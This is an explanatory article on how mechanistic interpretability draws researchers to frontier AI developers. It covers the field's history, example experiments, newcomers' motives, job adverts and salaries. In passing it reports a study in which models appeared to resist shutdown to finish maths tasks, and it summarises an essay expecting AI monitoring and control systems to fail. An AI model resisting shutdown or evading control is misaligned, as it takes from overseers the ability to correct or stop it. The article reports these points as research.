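# Mechanistic interpretability as a recruiting draw for frontier AI developers

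## What interpretability research is and who employs people to do it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks by working out which internal computations turn a given input into a given output. People in AI safety usually shorten the name to "interpretability", although that word also covers older and looser ways of explaining a model's behaviour. The field exists because nobody writes a modern AI model line by line. A neural network is a very large collection of numbers, which an automatic training process adjusts until the network does its task well. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

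Many people take up interpretability as a way into AI safety research, which tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, employ interpretability teams, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Interpretability is therefore a plausible recruiting draw. A student who worries about AI might take it up and end up working at a company whose main output is more capable AI.

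### A rhyme chosen in advance

Twenty-seven authors at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025. The paper presents case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight commercial language model. Because a language model produces text roughly one word at a time, one study examined when it settles on a rhyme in a poem. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They had expected it to improvise until the last word and only then pick a rhyme, according to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers.

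To check, the researchers broke the model's internal activity down into "features", patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features drove which others. Features for candidate rhymes, including "rabbit", were active before the model wrote any of the second line. This alone was only a correlation, so the researchers altered the features to see whether the output changed. When they subtracted the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they inserted the pattern for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. The same method worked on a question of fact. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model represented Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced Texas with California at that step, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

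Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it captures may be an artefact of the tools. It also says a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words.

The finding also does not hold for language models in general. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ran two tests on open models from three families. They first trained a simple classifier to predict the coming rhyme from the model's internal state at the line break. It succeeded, and did better on larger models. They then replaced that state with one from a run with a different rhyme, to see whether the output would change to match. This worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where the replacement switched 63 percent of completions to the other rhyme at the most effective layer. The other models they tested, up to 70 billion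 parameters, carried the information at the line break but made almost no use of it there. They relied on the last word of the first line throughout. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) likewise describes models that begin the second line with little planning and find the rhyme near its end. Much of the skill in interpretability research is distinguishing information that is merely present in a network from information the network uses.

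### Safety work and capabilities work

Safety work mainly aims to reduce harm from AI models, while capabilities work mainly makes them more capable or cheaper to run. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models how a frontier developer divides its computing power, makes a similar distinction and treats the two as competing for the same chips. Its reference case allocates half the computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers. These figures are assumptions, not measurements of any company.

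One of the two definitions classifies research by its aim and the other by its effect, so a single project can meet both. Work on induction heads is an example. These are components of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They look back for an earlier occurrence of the current word and help the model repeat what came after it. Given "A B A B A", they favour "B". Researchers at Anthropic described them as part of an effort to understand how language models work inside. Neel Nanda, one of those researchers, later told the podcast AXRP about a paper on a rival architecture, which he identified as S4, that compared its design with induction heads. It sounded to him as though the heads might have inspired the design, but he didn't know whether S4 was any good. Either way, a basic fact about how transformers copy text is useful both for auditing models and for building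 better ones, and the person who discovers it can't control who uses it.

Nanda called this possibility by far his best guess at how his work could do net harm. His rule of thumb was to worry most about publishing work that could help improve the largest models, and to worry less about general insights and studies of small models. By that rule, the work of company teams has since become riskier, because they now apply their methods to the models their employers sell. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) openly lists better training and better inference (running a finished model) among the field's goals, alongside monitoring models for signs of dangerous reasoning.

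### How the field came to sit partly inside companies

Chris Olah began the work now called mechanistic interpretability. In 2017, while he was at Google, he and his co-authors published studies in the online journal *Distill* that produced images of what individual parts of a vision network respond to. He continued at OpenAI with a series of *Distill* articles known as the Circuits thread, which ran from March 2020 to April 2021. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term, credits Olah with coining "mechanistic interpretability" in this period. He wanted to distinguish his approach from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an image classifier and which many researchers had come to distrust.

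A group of OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic in 2021. Researchers from the Circuits thread moved there and turned from images to language, under the new title of the Transformer Circuits thread. Academics in natural language processing had already been studying the inner workings of language models for years, and had run a popular workshop on the subject, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. The newcomers mostly didn't know this literature. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, they came from outside language research or from outside machine learning altogether, often because they believed that language models posed an existential risk that deeper understanding could reduce. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops.

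The field grew up around a company and a social movement as much as around a method, and people still use the term "mechanistic interpretability" in ways that reflect this. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings in use. The strict technical meaning covers research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, while a looser one covers any inspection of a network's internals. The term can also mean whatever the community around Olah's work and AI safety produces, or simply all interpretability research. Counts of "interpretability researchers" will differ a good deal depending on which meaning is used.

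Other frontier developers followed. Nanda left Anthropic, worked independently for a time, and then joined the language model interpretability team at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind). He now leads that team. OpenAI had lost much of the Circuits group, but it returned to the subject in 2023, when Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the first Circuits article, launched an effort to label neurons automatically. Only about 2 percent of the neurons were judged readable, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

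### Who employs interpretability researchers now

Author lists give a rough picture of who employs interpretability researchers. The January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues has 29 authors, of whom five gave Anthropic or Google DeepMind as their affiliation and none gave OpenAI. Nine were at universities, including MIT, Harvard, Northeastern and Tel Aviv, and two were at start-ups. The other 13 were at non-profits and other independent groups. Six of those were at Apollo Research, which is over-represented because it wrote the review on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences. The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues is much more heavily academic, with only one of its 27 authors naming a frontier developer, alongside MIT. Academics have more reason than company staff to write long surveys, and the lists don't show who employs the researchers who don't write them.

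Anthropic describes interpretability as a foundation for AI safety on its team page, which gives no headcount. In a job advertisement, the company calls interpretability one of its core research bets on AI safety and says the team is hiring engineers and scientists. The work of such teams has changed. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) recounts optimism in 2023, followed by two years in which methods that had worked on toy models failed on real ones and different teams' maps of the same model disagreed. According to his profile at MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety research, Nanda has grown more pessimistic since mid-2024 about complete reverse-engineering and more hopeful about practical uses such as monitoring. Anthropic also now emphasises applying its methods to real models.

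Start-ups are the newest employers, and Goodfire is the most prominent. SV Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) lists Anthropic among Goodfire's investors and describes a team from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The company markets its tools for shaping a model's behaviour and improving its performance, so the overlap between safety and capabilities is part of the sales pitch. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (PR Newswire, *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation*).

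Researchers move between these employers, and not only towards the largest companies. Cammarata is now at Goodfire. In October 2026 he argued, based on a preliminary audit of an open model, that neurons are far more readable than his OpenAI project had suggested. According to IBTimes UK, Nanda replied that this did not significantly change the big picture. Bilal Chughtai seems to have moved from Apollo Research to Google DeepMind. He gave Apollo as his affiliation on the January 2025 review, and in 2026 he is listed among the main contributors to a paper that Joshua Engels presents as a collaboration involving Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

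### The recruiting claim

At least early on, interpretability researchers did not give recruitment to companies as a reason for doing the research. Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) collects 19 arguments he had heard for why the research would reduce existential risk. Most are technical, such as checking a finished model for deception before release or noticing during training that something has gone wrong. The closest to recruitment appears under evidence about threat models, which are accounts of how an AI system might cause a catastrophe. Nanda wrote that a real example of a feared failure would make it easier to convince sceptics and "maybe get more people to work on it". A small discussion group that rated the arguments put this heading fourth.

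That is recruitment to a problem, and it doesn't mention an employer. The omission shouldn't carry much weight, though. Nanda wrote the post in one to three hours, and he was listing ways the research might help, while a shift in where people work could happen without anyone intending it.

The claim that interpretability draws recruits to frontier developers combines three separate claims: that interpretability attracts people into AI safety research, that it attracts them to frontier developers in particular, and that some of those who join these developers would otherwise have worked elsewhere. Each needs its own evidence, because it could be true even if the next were false.

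The claim that interpretability attracts people is the easiest to check, through applications, surveys of newcomers and the volume of research. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers on the subject across three venues in 2025, a 3.7-fold increase. An influx of people could explain this growth, but so could relabeling, since Saphra and Wiegreffe describe established academics who adopted the word "mechanistic" for work they were already doing.

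Determining whether interpretability steers people to frontier developers requires a comparison with people who entered AI safety through other topics, because a company that hires many safety researchers of every kind will hire some from interpretability too. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a careers podcast, reports that seven of the 50 junior researchers Nanda had mentored were working at major AI companies. Without a matching figure for mentors in other fields, it is unclear whether that share is high.

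The hardest part is establishing what a recruit would have done otherwise. Interpretability has moved someone into a frontier developer only if they would otherwise have worked elsewhere, such as at a university or a non-profit, and not if they would have joined the same company as an ordinary engineer. Employment records don't include the jobs people didn't take, so the evidence has to come from people's own accounts of their choices, or from comparing them with similar people who never encountered interpretability.

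## Why newcomers are drawn to interpretability

In 2023, newcomers to AI safety favoured interpretability at Apart Research and ML4Good. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other types of research hackathon. At the end of three consecutive ML4Good bootcamps on AI safety, interpretability was every student's first interest. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety students at the time, reported both observations in a critique of the field, and saw a similar pattern in the final projects at ARENA, another training programme.

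Both observations have possible explanations besides the subject's appeal. A hackathon favours topics on which a team can make progress in a few days, so a slower topic would draw fewer people even if newcomers thought it more important. The ML4Good students had just finished a course, and their teachers may have shaped their interests. Segerie had enough interpretability material for ten hours of classes, and he admitted that he had steered too many people towards the subject.

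Later evidence mostly concerns the size of the field or the impressions of people in it. In 2025 Wiblin said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, but a field can grow that much while attracting a smaller share of newcomers. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in July 2025 that he expected interpretability to be "disproportionately oversubscribed" compared with other safety research, mainly because it is "a bit of a nerd snipe", slang for a problem so absorbing that technical people drop what they were doing to work on it. He sees many newcomers because he mentors a new group of junior researchers every six months, but he gave no figures.

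### Feedback within minutes

Nanda says that short feedback loops motivate him a great deal and that other fields don't always offer them. One exercise he sets for beginners shows how short the loop can be. They try to make GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that runs on a laptop, write more cheerfully by changing its internal numbers rather than its prompt.

The beginner first asks a larger language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. GPT-2 Small then processes all 64, while the beginner records its activations, the numbers it computes along the way, at a middle layer. Averaging the activations over the happy prompts gives one vector (a list of numbers), and averaging over the sad prompts gives another. The beginner subtracts one from the other:

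v = mean(happy activations) − mean(sad activations)

The subtraction cancels most of what the two sets of prompts share, such as ordinary grammar, and leaves a direction that should be related to happiness. The beginner then gives the model unrelated prompts and adds a multiple of v to its activations at the same layer while it writes. A larger model rates the text written with and without the addition for happiness.

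If the ratings rise, the direction affects the mood of the text. If they stay flat, or the text turns to gibberish, the beginner can try another layer or a smaller multiple and have a new result in minutes. It is just as quick to check whether a random vector of the same length also raises the ratings, which would mean there is a problem with the test, and whether a cheerful prompt works as well as the vector. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people excited by such demonstrations rarely ask him about the simpler alternative of prompting. He advises beginners to spend one to five days on each of their first projects, and to change approach if they have learned nothing after two hours.

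*Returning to ARC*, an essay on alignment research, raises a question that is much harder to start on, which is when systems for monitoring and controlling AI will stop working. Some researchers build these systems to stop an AI from carrying out a malicious plan. Even the optimists among them expect the systems to fail eventually, because people who depend on advice they can't trust will no longer recognise malicious behaviour when someone points it out to them. The essay's author has no idea when that will happen, and thinks it plausible that all such methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

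A newcomer with a free weekend can't do much research on overseeing models whose behaviour people can't judge. An experiment would need a stand-in for such a model, and researchers could argue for years over whether the stand-in was a good one. At the end of the weekend, the newcomer might not know whether they had made any progress.

Quick feedback can mislead, because an experiment can succeed for a reason other than the one the researcher had in mind. Nanda gave Wiblin the example of a method from David Bau's research group for editing a model's factual knowledge. The group trained a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, so it seemed to have absorbed the new fact and its implications. But when later researchers mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model again said Rome.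 In Nanda's view, the edit had left the old record in place and added a very loud new one on top of it.

Nanda ran into the same problem in his own work. He supervised a paper on how tiny networks perform group composition, a mathematical operation that generalises addition. He started with a hypothesis, found evidence for it and published. A second paper showed that the explanation missed several important things, and a third found gaps in both. He told 80,000 Hours that he thinks he believes the third, though he isn't entirely sure. Beginners who get a result in minutes may need much longer to find out whether they have explained it correctly.

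Other areas of AI safety also offer fast experiments. People who work on AI control, which designs safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to get around them, have told Nanda that a talent for experiments is very useful there too. Quick feedback therefore better explains why newcomers would choose interpretability over conceptual questions than why they would choose it over other experimental safety work.

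### Small budgets and good tutorials

Newcomers can start interpretability research with little money. Nanda told Wiblin that it needs unusually little computing power compared with capabilities research on the largest models, because researchers can study a language model that somebody else has trained and released. Some projects do need a tool that takes a lot of computing power to train, such as a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into features. But researchers can train one once and reuse it many times with little further computing. A student outside any university or company can begin on a free online service and later rent a more powerful chip by the hour.

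Low cost isn't unique to interpretability, as one of Nanda's own projects shows. His team investigated a demonstration in which models seemed to resist shutdown while they still had maths problems to finish. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether the maths or the shutdown instruction took priority. When they told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the resistance fell to zero.

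The researchers never had to look inside the model. Nanda told Wiblin that anyone could have done this work outside a large lab with an open model. A newcomer with little money could therefore study how models behave for about the same cost as studying their internals.

The fields differ more clearly in their teaching materials. Nanda says that interpretability has better ones than some newer areas, such as AI control and model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the result. People who learn from the best available tutorials will tend to end up in the field those tutorials cover. Nanda, who wrote or recorded some of the material, also told 80,000 Hours that the situation could change quite rapidly. If so, interpretability attracts newcomers partly because earlier enthusiasts put effort into teaching, and another field could do the same.

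### Mathematics, brains and beauty

Nanda trained as a mathematician, and an early project on modular addition particularly inspired him. Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. He examined the numbers inside a network that had learned this task and found that it used an unexpectedly beautiful method based on trigonometry.

The network represented each number as an angle on a circle. To add two numbers, it combined their angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. A full turn leads back to the start, just as a clock starts over after twelve, so the method handles the wrap-around without an extra step. The network learned this method in training, without anyone programming trigonometry into it.

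A result like this appeals to someone who has a mathematics degree and wants to use it. Segerie says he had a background in mathematics and machine learning, wanted to reuse it, and went into interpretability without asking many questions.

Day-to-day work in the field is less mathematical than some newcomers expect. Nanda told Wiblin that he sometimes meets people who believe they must study advanced mathematics before starting. Apart from a few niche exceptions, he has only used linear algebra and the basics of probability, information theory and optimisation. He now thinks interpreting small networks trained on tasks like modular addition isn't very productive. He also told 80,000 Hours that his taste for complex, elegant ideas, which many of his colleagues share, is often misleading. People attracted by elegance can then find that the useful work is mostly careful, rather plain experiments.

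Physicists have a similar reason for caution. Nanda's favourite comparison for interpretability is biology, which he describes as complex and lacking the elegant laws of physics. Someone who hopes to derive a network's behaviour from a few principles may be disappointed.

People trained in neuroscience have better reason to be drawn to interpretability. Researchers can read every activation in an artificial network and rerun it under identical conditions with a single change, neither of which is possible with a living brain. Nanda gave Wiblin the example of finding where a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, using the kind of replacement that Ma and Rui tried on rhymes. A researcher takes activations from a question about Jordan and puts them into the model's run on a question about the baseball player Babe Ruth. If the answer changes to basketball, those activations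 carried the fact about Jordan.

This gives neuroscientists a good reason to be interested, but it doesn't show how many have switched fields. Nanda also pointed out that many people have worked on neuroscience for decades, while only a couple of hundred have worked on interpretability, for a few years.

The attraction Nanda describes most personally is beauty. He finds the problems "very pretty" and says he feels excited about understanding things. A person's own word is about the best evidence of their taste, but Nanda stayed in the field. People who tried interpretability, found it tedious and left are much less likely to give interviews about it.

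### The dispute over motives

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024), a short online essay, suggests a less flattering explanation by analogy with the space race. Its author was surprised that the space race took 4.4 percent of the US federal budget at its peak, and a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon requires very similar technology to landing one on a Soviet city. The author wonders how much more enthusiastic the Apollo scientists were because they could think of their work as a great scientific endeavour.

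The essay makes the same argument about interpretability. Tools that partly open up a neural network could help a company find where its models are inefficient, so commercial pressure favours this research, while the researchers can tell themselves that they are doing pure safety work. A footnote adds that people copy those who show signs of doing well, and the author thinks interpretability researchers have more wealth, confidence and growing support than people who work on the more philosophical side of alignment.

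Commenters challenged both halves of the comparison. One disputed the history, writing that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles and that NASA tended to adapt existing military rockets, rather than the military adapting NASA's.

Other commenters had simpler explanations for interpretability's popularity. One thought people choose it because they can define a project, make progress and see results quickly, whereas most research that might help align much more capable systems is miserable to work on. This commenter often argues that more people should take on the miserable problems anyway, but didn't think commercial incentives were needed to explain why they don't.

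Another commenter was confident that a fair share of young alignment researchers go into interpretability because it gives them career capital as machine-learning engineers. The replies mostly discussed instead whether companies sponsor junior researchers for the same reason. A further commenter stressed respectability, writing that interpretability is easier to understand than most alignment research and seems less strange to academics or to anyone who hasn't spent long thinking about alignment.

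Respectability is the best supported of the three explanations, because the commenter who proposed it had talked to a fair number of people who joined the field to work on interpretability. The mostly academic author list of the survey by Barez and colleagues also fits this explanation, although established academics are not newcomers. But the commenter didn't say how many people they had talked to, and newcomers may prefer to cite cleaner projects rather than the prospect of a well-paid job. The commenter who stressed career capital was confident but gave no evidence. The argument about quick progress is based on what the work is like and on the assumption that most people avoid misery when they can.

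In a later review of *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, its author mostly stood by the essay. The review restates the main claim as being that interpretability can't save the world by itself and has strong potential to boost capabilities, which doesn't address why people choose the field. The author acknowledged that commenters had raised other explanations for that choice, including training for ordinary machine-learning jobs.

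That retreat is probably right, because the two sides were partly answering different questions. An engineer could have joined Apollo out of love for the moon while Congress paid for it because of the Soviet Union. A student might choose interpretability because she finds the problems elegant, then get a job in it because a company expects the research to pay off. Asking newcomers about their motives wouldn't settle the essay's claim about commercial pressure, since they could truthfully answer "curiosity" whether or not the claim was right.

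### Skills before the subject, or after it

A commenter on the essay raised another possible difficulty for the career-capital explanation. They asked whether the cause might run the other way, so that people who already have experience or interest in machine-learning engineering choose interpretability because it suits them. Either explanation would account for a field full of capable engineers who could get ordinary industry jobs.

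People may take up interpretability to gain engineering skills, or because they already have them. If the first is true, the field should appeal most to people who lack those skills; if the second is true, experienced engineers should be over-represented among applicants from the start. A survey could test this by asking people about their work history and their preferred research area before they took any AI safety course, and then checking where they went.

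The available anecdotes weakly suggest that people have relevant skills before they enter the field. Nanda and Segerie both had relevant training before they found it. A recent graduate with some programming experience, responding to an article that promoted interpretability research, hesitated to commit because the field might be too niche to help with later technical jobs or further study, which is nearly the opposite of the career-capital explanation. The graduate had also noticed that most entry-level roles and fellowships seemed to want people with engineering experience.

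If that impression is accurate, selection alone could explain much of the pattern, because programmes and employers that prefer experienced engineers will fill the field with them, whatever the applicants' motives. The people with the most career capital to gain would also be the least likely to get in.

Some evidence points the other way. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people struggling to get into any area of AI safety might benefit from learning some interpretability, partly for the technical skills. Anyone who follows that advice is choosing the subject for career capital, though the career they have in mind may be in another branch of safety research rather than in ordinary engineering.

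### The honeypot argument

Segerie considered outreach the best argument for interpretability that he had found so far, and he used interpretability in his own teaching. He compared the field to a honeypot because it attracts new technical people so well. One reason is that it gives them something concrete to see. He liked the example of a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, in which researchers had found an internal representation of the board. He thought this was a useful way to show people that such models do more than parrot their training data.

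Segerie objected to recruits staying in interpretability after it had drawn them in. He thought they would probably do more good in another area unless they had a strong comparative advantage in interpretability. He suggested technical work to make AI regulation more robust, and research on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. He also joked about using interpretability as a honeypot for senior capabilities researchers, so that they would have less time to make models more capable.

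The plan depends on people being willing and able to move, and at least one person has. Cody Rushing, whom Nanda mentored in interpretability through MATS, now works full time on AI control at the non-profit Redwood Research. Nanda thinks this is great, and he sometimes tells people to pursue opportunities outside interpretability. He agrees with Segerie that someone who is indifferent between interpretability and a more neglected field should probably pick the more neglected one.

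Nanda thinks many people in AI safety overestimate how easily a researcher can switch areas, and he expects he would be much less effective in another one. His interviewer at 80,000 Hours found it hard to believe that a 19-year-old could be well suited to interpretability and badly suited to AI control. Nanda replied that he had no data from randomised trials. His impression was that some excellent junior researchers are flexible enough to succeed almost anywhere, while others depend on short feedback loops and would find ordinary machine learning much less motivating.

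A recruit's reason for choosing interpretability therefore matters to Segerie's plan. Someone who came for the tutorials or the engineering practice could take what they learned to AI control and lose very little. Someone who came because the problems were pretty and the results arrived within minutes would be harder to redirect, because work on a question like the one in *Returning to ARC* would lack those rewards.

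## How companies show interpretability work to potential recruits

Olah, Carter and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Circuits Updates* that there were perhaps only 50 full-time jobs in interpretability in early 2024. About a third were at Anthropic, whose team had 17 people and had hired ten during 2023. The estimate appeared in a notice about vacancies for people considering a career in interpretability. The notice opened a collection of technical notes, ahead of advice on training sparse autoencoders.

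Notes like these mostly reach people who already follow the research. To reach everyone else, companies have plain-language articles, demonstrations, podcasts and job adverts.

### Articles, demonstrations and tools

Anthropic wrote at least one research article openly as a recruiting piece. *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) tells engineers that "this post is aimed at you" and asks them to apply. It came out a month after the company reported finding tens of millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. The interpretability team then had 18 members and wanted at least five senior engineers and two managers.

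The first engineering problem in the article is shuffling a very large dataset. A sparse autoencoder learns from a language model's activations, which engineers have to shuffle so that it doesn't learn patterns that come only from their order. This is easy while the data fits in one machine's memory, but the team's dataset had reached 100 terabytes. The team's first solution split the work into jobs that each read the entire dataset and wrote out a share of the result, which eventually took days.

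The replacement, which the team adapted from a blog post by the trading firm Jane Street, shuffles the data in passes. Each job reads its own slice of the data, shuffles it and splits it into, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together make up the first hundredth of the final order, the second files make up the next hundredth, and so on. This turns one large shuffle into 100 separate ones, each a hundredth of the size. If a machine can hold 100 gigabytes, two passes can handle 10 terabytes and three can handle 1,000, which is more than the team needed.

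None of this requires knowledge of neural networks, and Anthropic says the problem isn't novel. That makes it a good choice for a recruiting article, because an engineer who has never thought about interpretability can see that the team needs skills they already have.

Golden Gate Claude, a public demonstration from 2024, took even less background to understand. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains that the company amplified one model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Nanda's exercise for making GPT-2 Small more cheerful uses the same principle, but Golden Gate Claude applied it to a commercial model, and anyone could see the result.

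Two years later, Anthropic was still using the demonstration to describe its jobs. Its April 2026 advert, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, lists as one sample project a system for altering a model's internals at scale, "conceptually similar to Golden Gate Claude but for safety research". This shows that Anthropic later found the demonstration useful for attracting staff, but not that it made the demonstration for that purpose.

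Anthropic also introduces its research in everyday language on its website. On its team page, it describes one recent study as training Claude to translate its thoughts into readable text. It also recommends a Stanford lecture by Josh Batson and a podcast with Emmanuel Ameisen, both members of the team. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026), Google DeepMind's safety team similarly refers candidates to Rohin Shah's interview with 80,000 Hours and to a course of five-minute talks.

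Released tools and models let outsiders try interpretability work. Ma and Rui, for example, ran some of their rhyme tests on one of Google's open Gemma models. A 2026 Google advert for a team outside Google DeepMind, *Research Scientist, Mechanistic Interpretability, Special Projects*, lists maintaining open-source tools and writing blog posts for the AI safety community among the duties. The stated purposes are to speed up research and communicate ideas, but the people who use the tools and read the posts are also the most likely to apply.

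A company's papers can also give a beginner a first research question. In *On Learning Mechanistic Interpretability*, a self-taught learner plans to test whether a circuit found on one prompt also produces the model's behavior on other prompts of the same kind, and refers to Anthropic's *Biology* paper in describing the project. The learner plans to have Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, write most of the code.

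### Anthropic's adverts in 2024 and 2026

Anthropic begins the April 2024 version of its job posting for *Research Scientist, Interpretability* by asking readers if they ever see what language models can do and wonder, "How do these things work? How can we trust them?" It used the same opening for engineers that year and was still using it for both jobs in 2026.

The opening appeals first to curiosity and then to worry. In the next sentence, Anthropic connects the two by saying it believes that a mechanistic understanding is the most robust way to make advanced AI systems safe. It doesn't compare interpretability with other kinds of safety research. The claim remained in 2026, despite doubts like Nanda's about complete reverse-engineering.

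The recommended reading changed more, moving from mainly the ideas behind the field to what Anthropic had done with them. In 2024 Anthropic suggested an introductory essay, the first article of the Circuits thread and a reading list that a former team member maintained. It also listed its own papers, which were mostly about small models. In its January 2026 job advert, it recommended an introduction by Olah, an episode of the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and the engineering article with its accompanying video. The list of papers now included studies of Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic noted were both production models.

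The requirements for scientists hardly changed. Both versions list a strong research record in any field, some previous interpretability work, familiarity with Python and a tolerance for messy experiments. Both also describe research and engineering as two sides of the same coin, but only the 2024 version adds that Anthropic has no boundaries between the two and expects all technical staff to contribute to both.

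Anthropic's requirements for engineers became more specialised. In mid-2024 it wanted generalists who could build data pipelines, run experiments and make better use of chips. By April 2026 it was asking for five to ten or more years of experience building software, but did not require research experience. It described engineering as a bottleneck and said the team's methods were now part of safety audits of its most advanced models, "with real deadlines".

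To reassure engineers who are new to the field, the 2026 advert describes how much of the work will be familiar. Training the tools that find features "looks a lot like model pretraining", the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. The team also runs a version of the software that serves finished models, modified so that researchers can change a model's activations while it is writing. An engineer who has built commercial models can see from these similarities that they could do interpretability, and someone hired for interpretability could probably do the commercial job too.

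### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind emphasise

OpenAI appeals to recruits in much the same way as Anthropic. In its June 2026 advert *Researcher, Interpretability*, OpenAI calls its team "collaborative and curiosity-driven" and wants recruits who are deeply curious and have thought hard about how to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The first duty listed is to develop and publish research. Applicants may have a background in AI safety, interpretability or "spiritually related disciplines", a phrase broad enough to include newcomers to the field. By September OpenAI was also advertising a very similar job, *Researcher, Alignment Interpretability*.

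Google DeepMind puts more emphasis on usefulness. Its 2025 advert, *Research Scientist, Interpretability of LLMs*, describes a team that wants interpretability to be directly useful, currently for controlling models. The team treats control as a test of an explanation, because an explanation that researchers can use to do something useful with a model is probably at least partly right.

Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) presents interpretability as one part of a broader safety job. Recruits might use it to investigate why a model misbehaved or whether a model can tell when someone is testing it. Other parts of the team work on alignment methods and on controls for Google DeepMind's own AI agents.

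That team also openly selects for motivation. Farquhar and Shah want people who accept that AGI might arrive soon and could threaten humanity's existence, and they ask applicants without relevant experience to explain why they want to enter the field. Anthropic asks its interpretability engineers only to be curious about the research and its role in safety, and to care about the ethics and social impact of their work. Farquhar and Shah also say that their interviews allow AI coding agents, and that they think most candidates who choose not to use them will fail.

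### Amodei's appeal to researchers

Amodei's essay is for a wider audience than an advert. He says interpretability needs more researchers, whether they work at companies, universities or non-profits. He thinks this is an ideal time to join the field because recent research on circuits, groups of features that work together, has opened up many directions at once. He also encourages Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into their own teams.

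Amodei considers interpretability a natural fit for academics and independent researchers, since it resembles basic science and, as Nanda also says, can be done with few resources. He writes that the field needs "many more" of them. He also encourages scientists from other fields to consider it, especially neuroscientists, who could apply some of the findings to their own subject. He ends that passage by mentioning that Anthropic has open jobs for research scientists and engineers.

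A reader could follow almost all of this advice without working for Anthropic. But a footnote makes academia, one of the alternatives, sound less welcoming. Amodei writes that mechanistic interpretability sometimes meets strong cultural resistance there, and he is concerned by reports that a major conference rejected a popular workshop on the subject on what seemed to be a pretext. The essay is therefore an appeal for the field that also advertises the company. It doesn't show how many readers responded to either.

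### Models, computing power and pay

Farquhar and Shah explain most clearly what a frontier developer can offer. Their team has access to frontier models, information about how the company made them and a lot of computing power, so it can do safety research that would be hard anywhere else. An outsider can download an open model, but normally can't look inside a commercial model before its release or find out exactly how the developer trained it. Anthropic's engineers work with petabytes of activations, and OpenAI promises projects that it is "uniquely suited to pursue".

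Farquhar and Shah often have ideas for projects that gain little from being done inside a company, and they encourage interested team members to supervise such projects externally. When Google DeepMind set up a team to apply interpretability to its commercial models, it warned candidates that they would have much less autonomy than in a typical PhD, might have to do some tedious engineering, and wouldn't be able to publish certain details about Gemini, the company's main family of models.

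Pay is easier to compare, because adverts for jobs in the United States often give a salary range.

| Employer | Job | Date | Annual salary | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Research scientist, interpretability | April 2024 | $280,000–600,000 | Strong research record |
| Anthropic | Research scientist, interpretability | January 2026 | $315,000–560,000 | Strong research record |
| Anthropic | Research engineer, interpretability | April 2026 | $315,000–560,000 | 5–10+ years |
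| OpenAI | Researcher, interpretability | June 2026 | $295,000–445,000 | 2+ years |
| OpenAI | Researcher, alignment interpretability | September 2026 | $295,000–500,000 | 2+ years |
| Google DeepMind | Research engineer, AGI safety | August 2026 | $174,000–253,000 | 3 years |
| Google | Research scientist, special projects | 2026 | $147,000–211,000 | PhD or equivalent |

Google's figures look low partly because they exclude bonuses and company shares. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer shares on top of salary, and in 2024 Anthropic told candidates that these would be a major part of their pay. It also promised to match donated shares at three to one, on up to half of an employee's grant. An employee who gave away $10,000 in shares would therefore direct $40,000 to charity, an unusually attractive offer for someone who chose the job to do good. The 2026 adverts still mention matching but no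 longer give a ratio.

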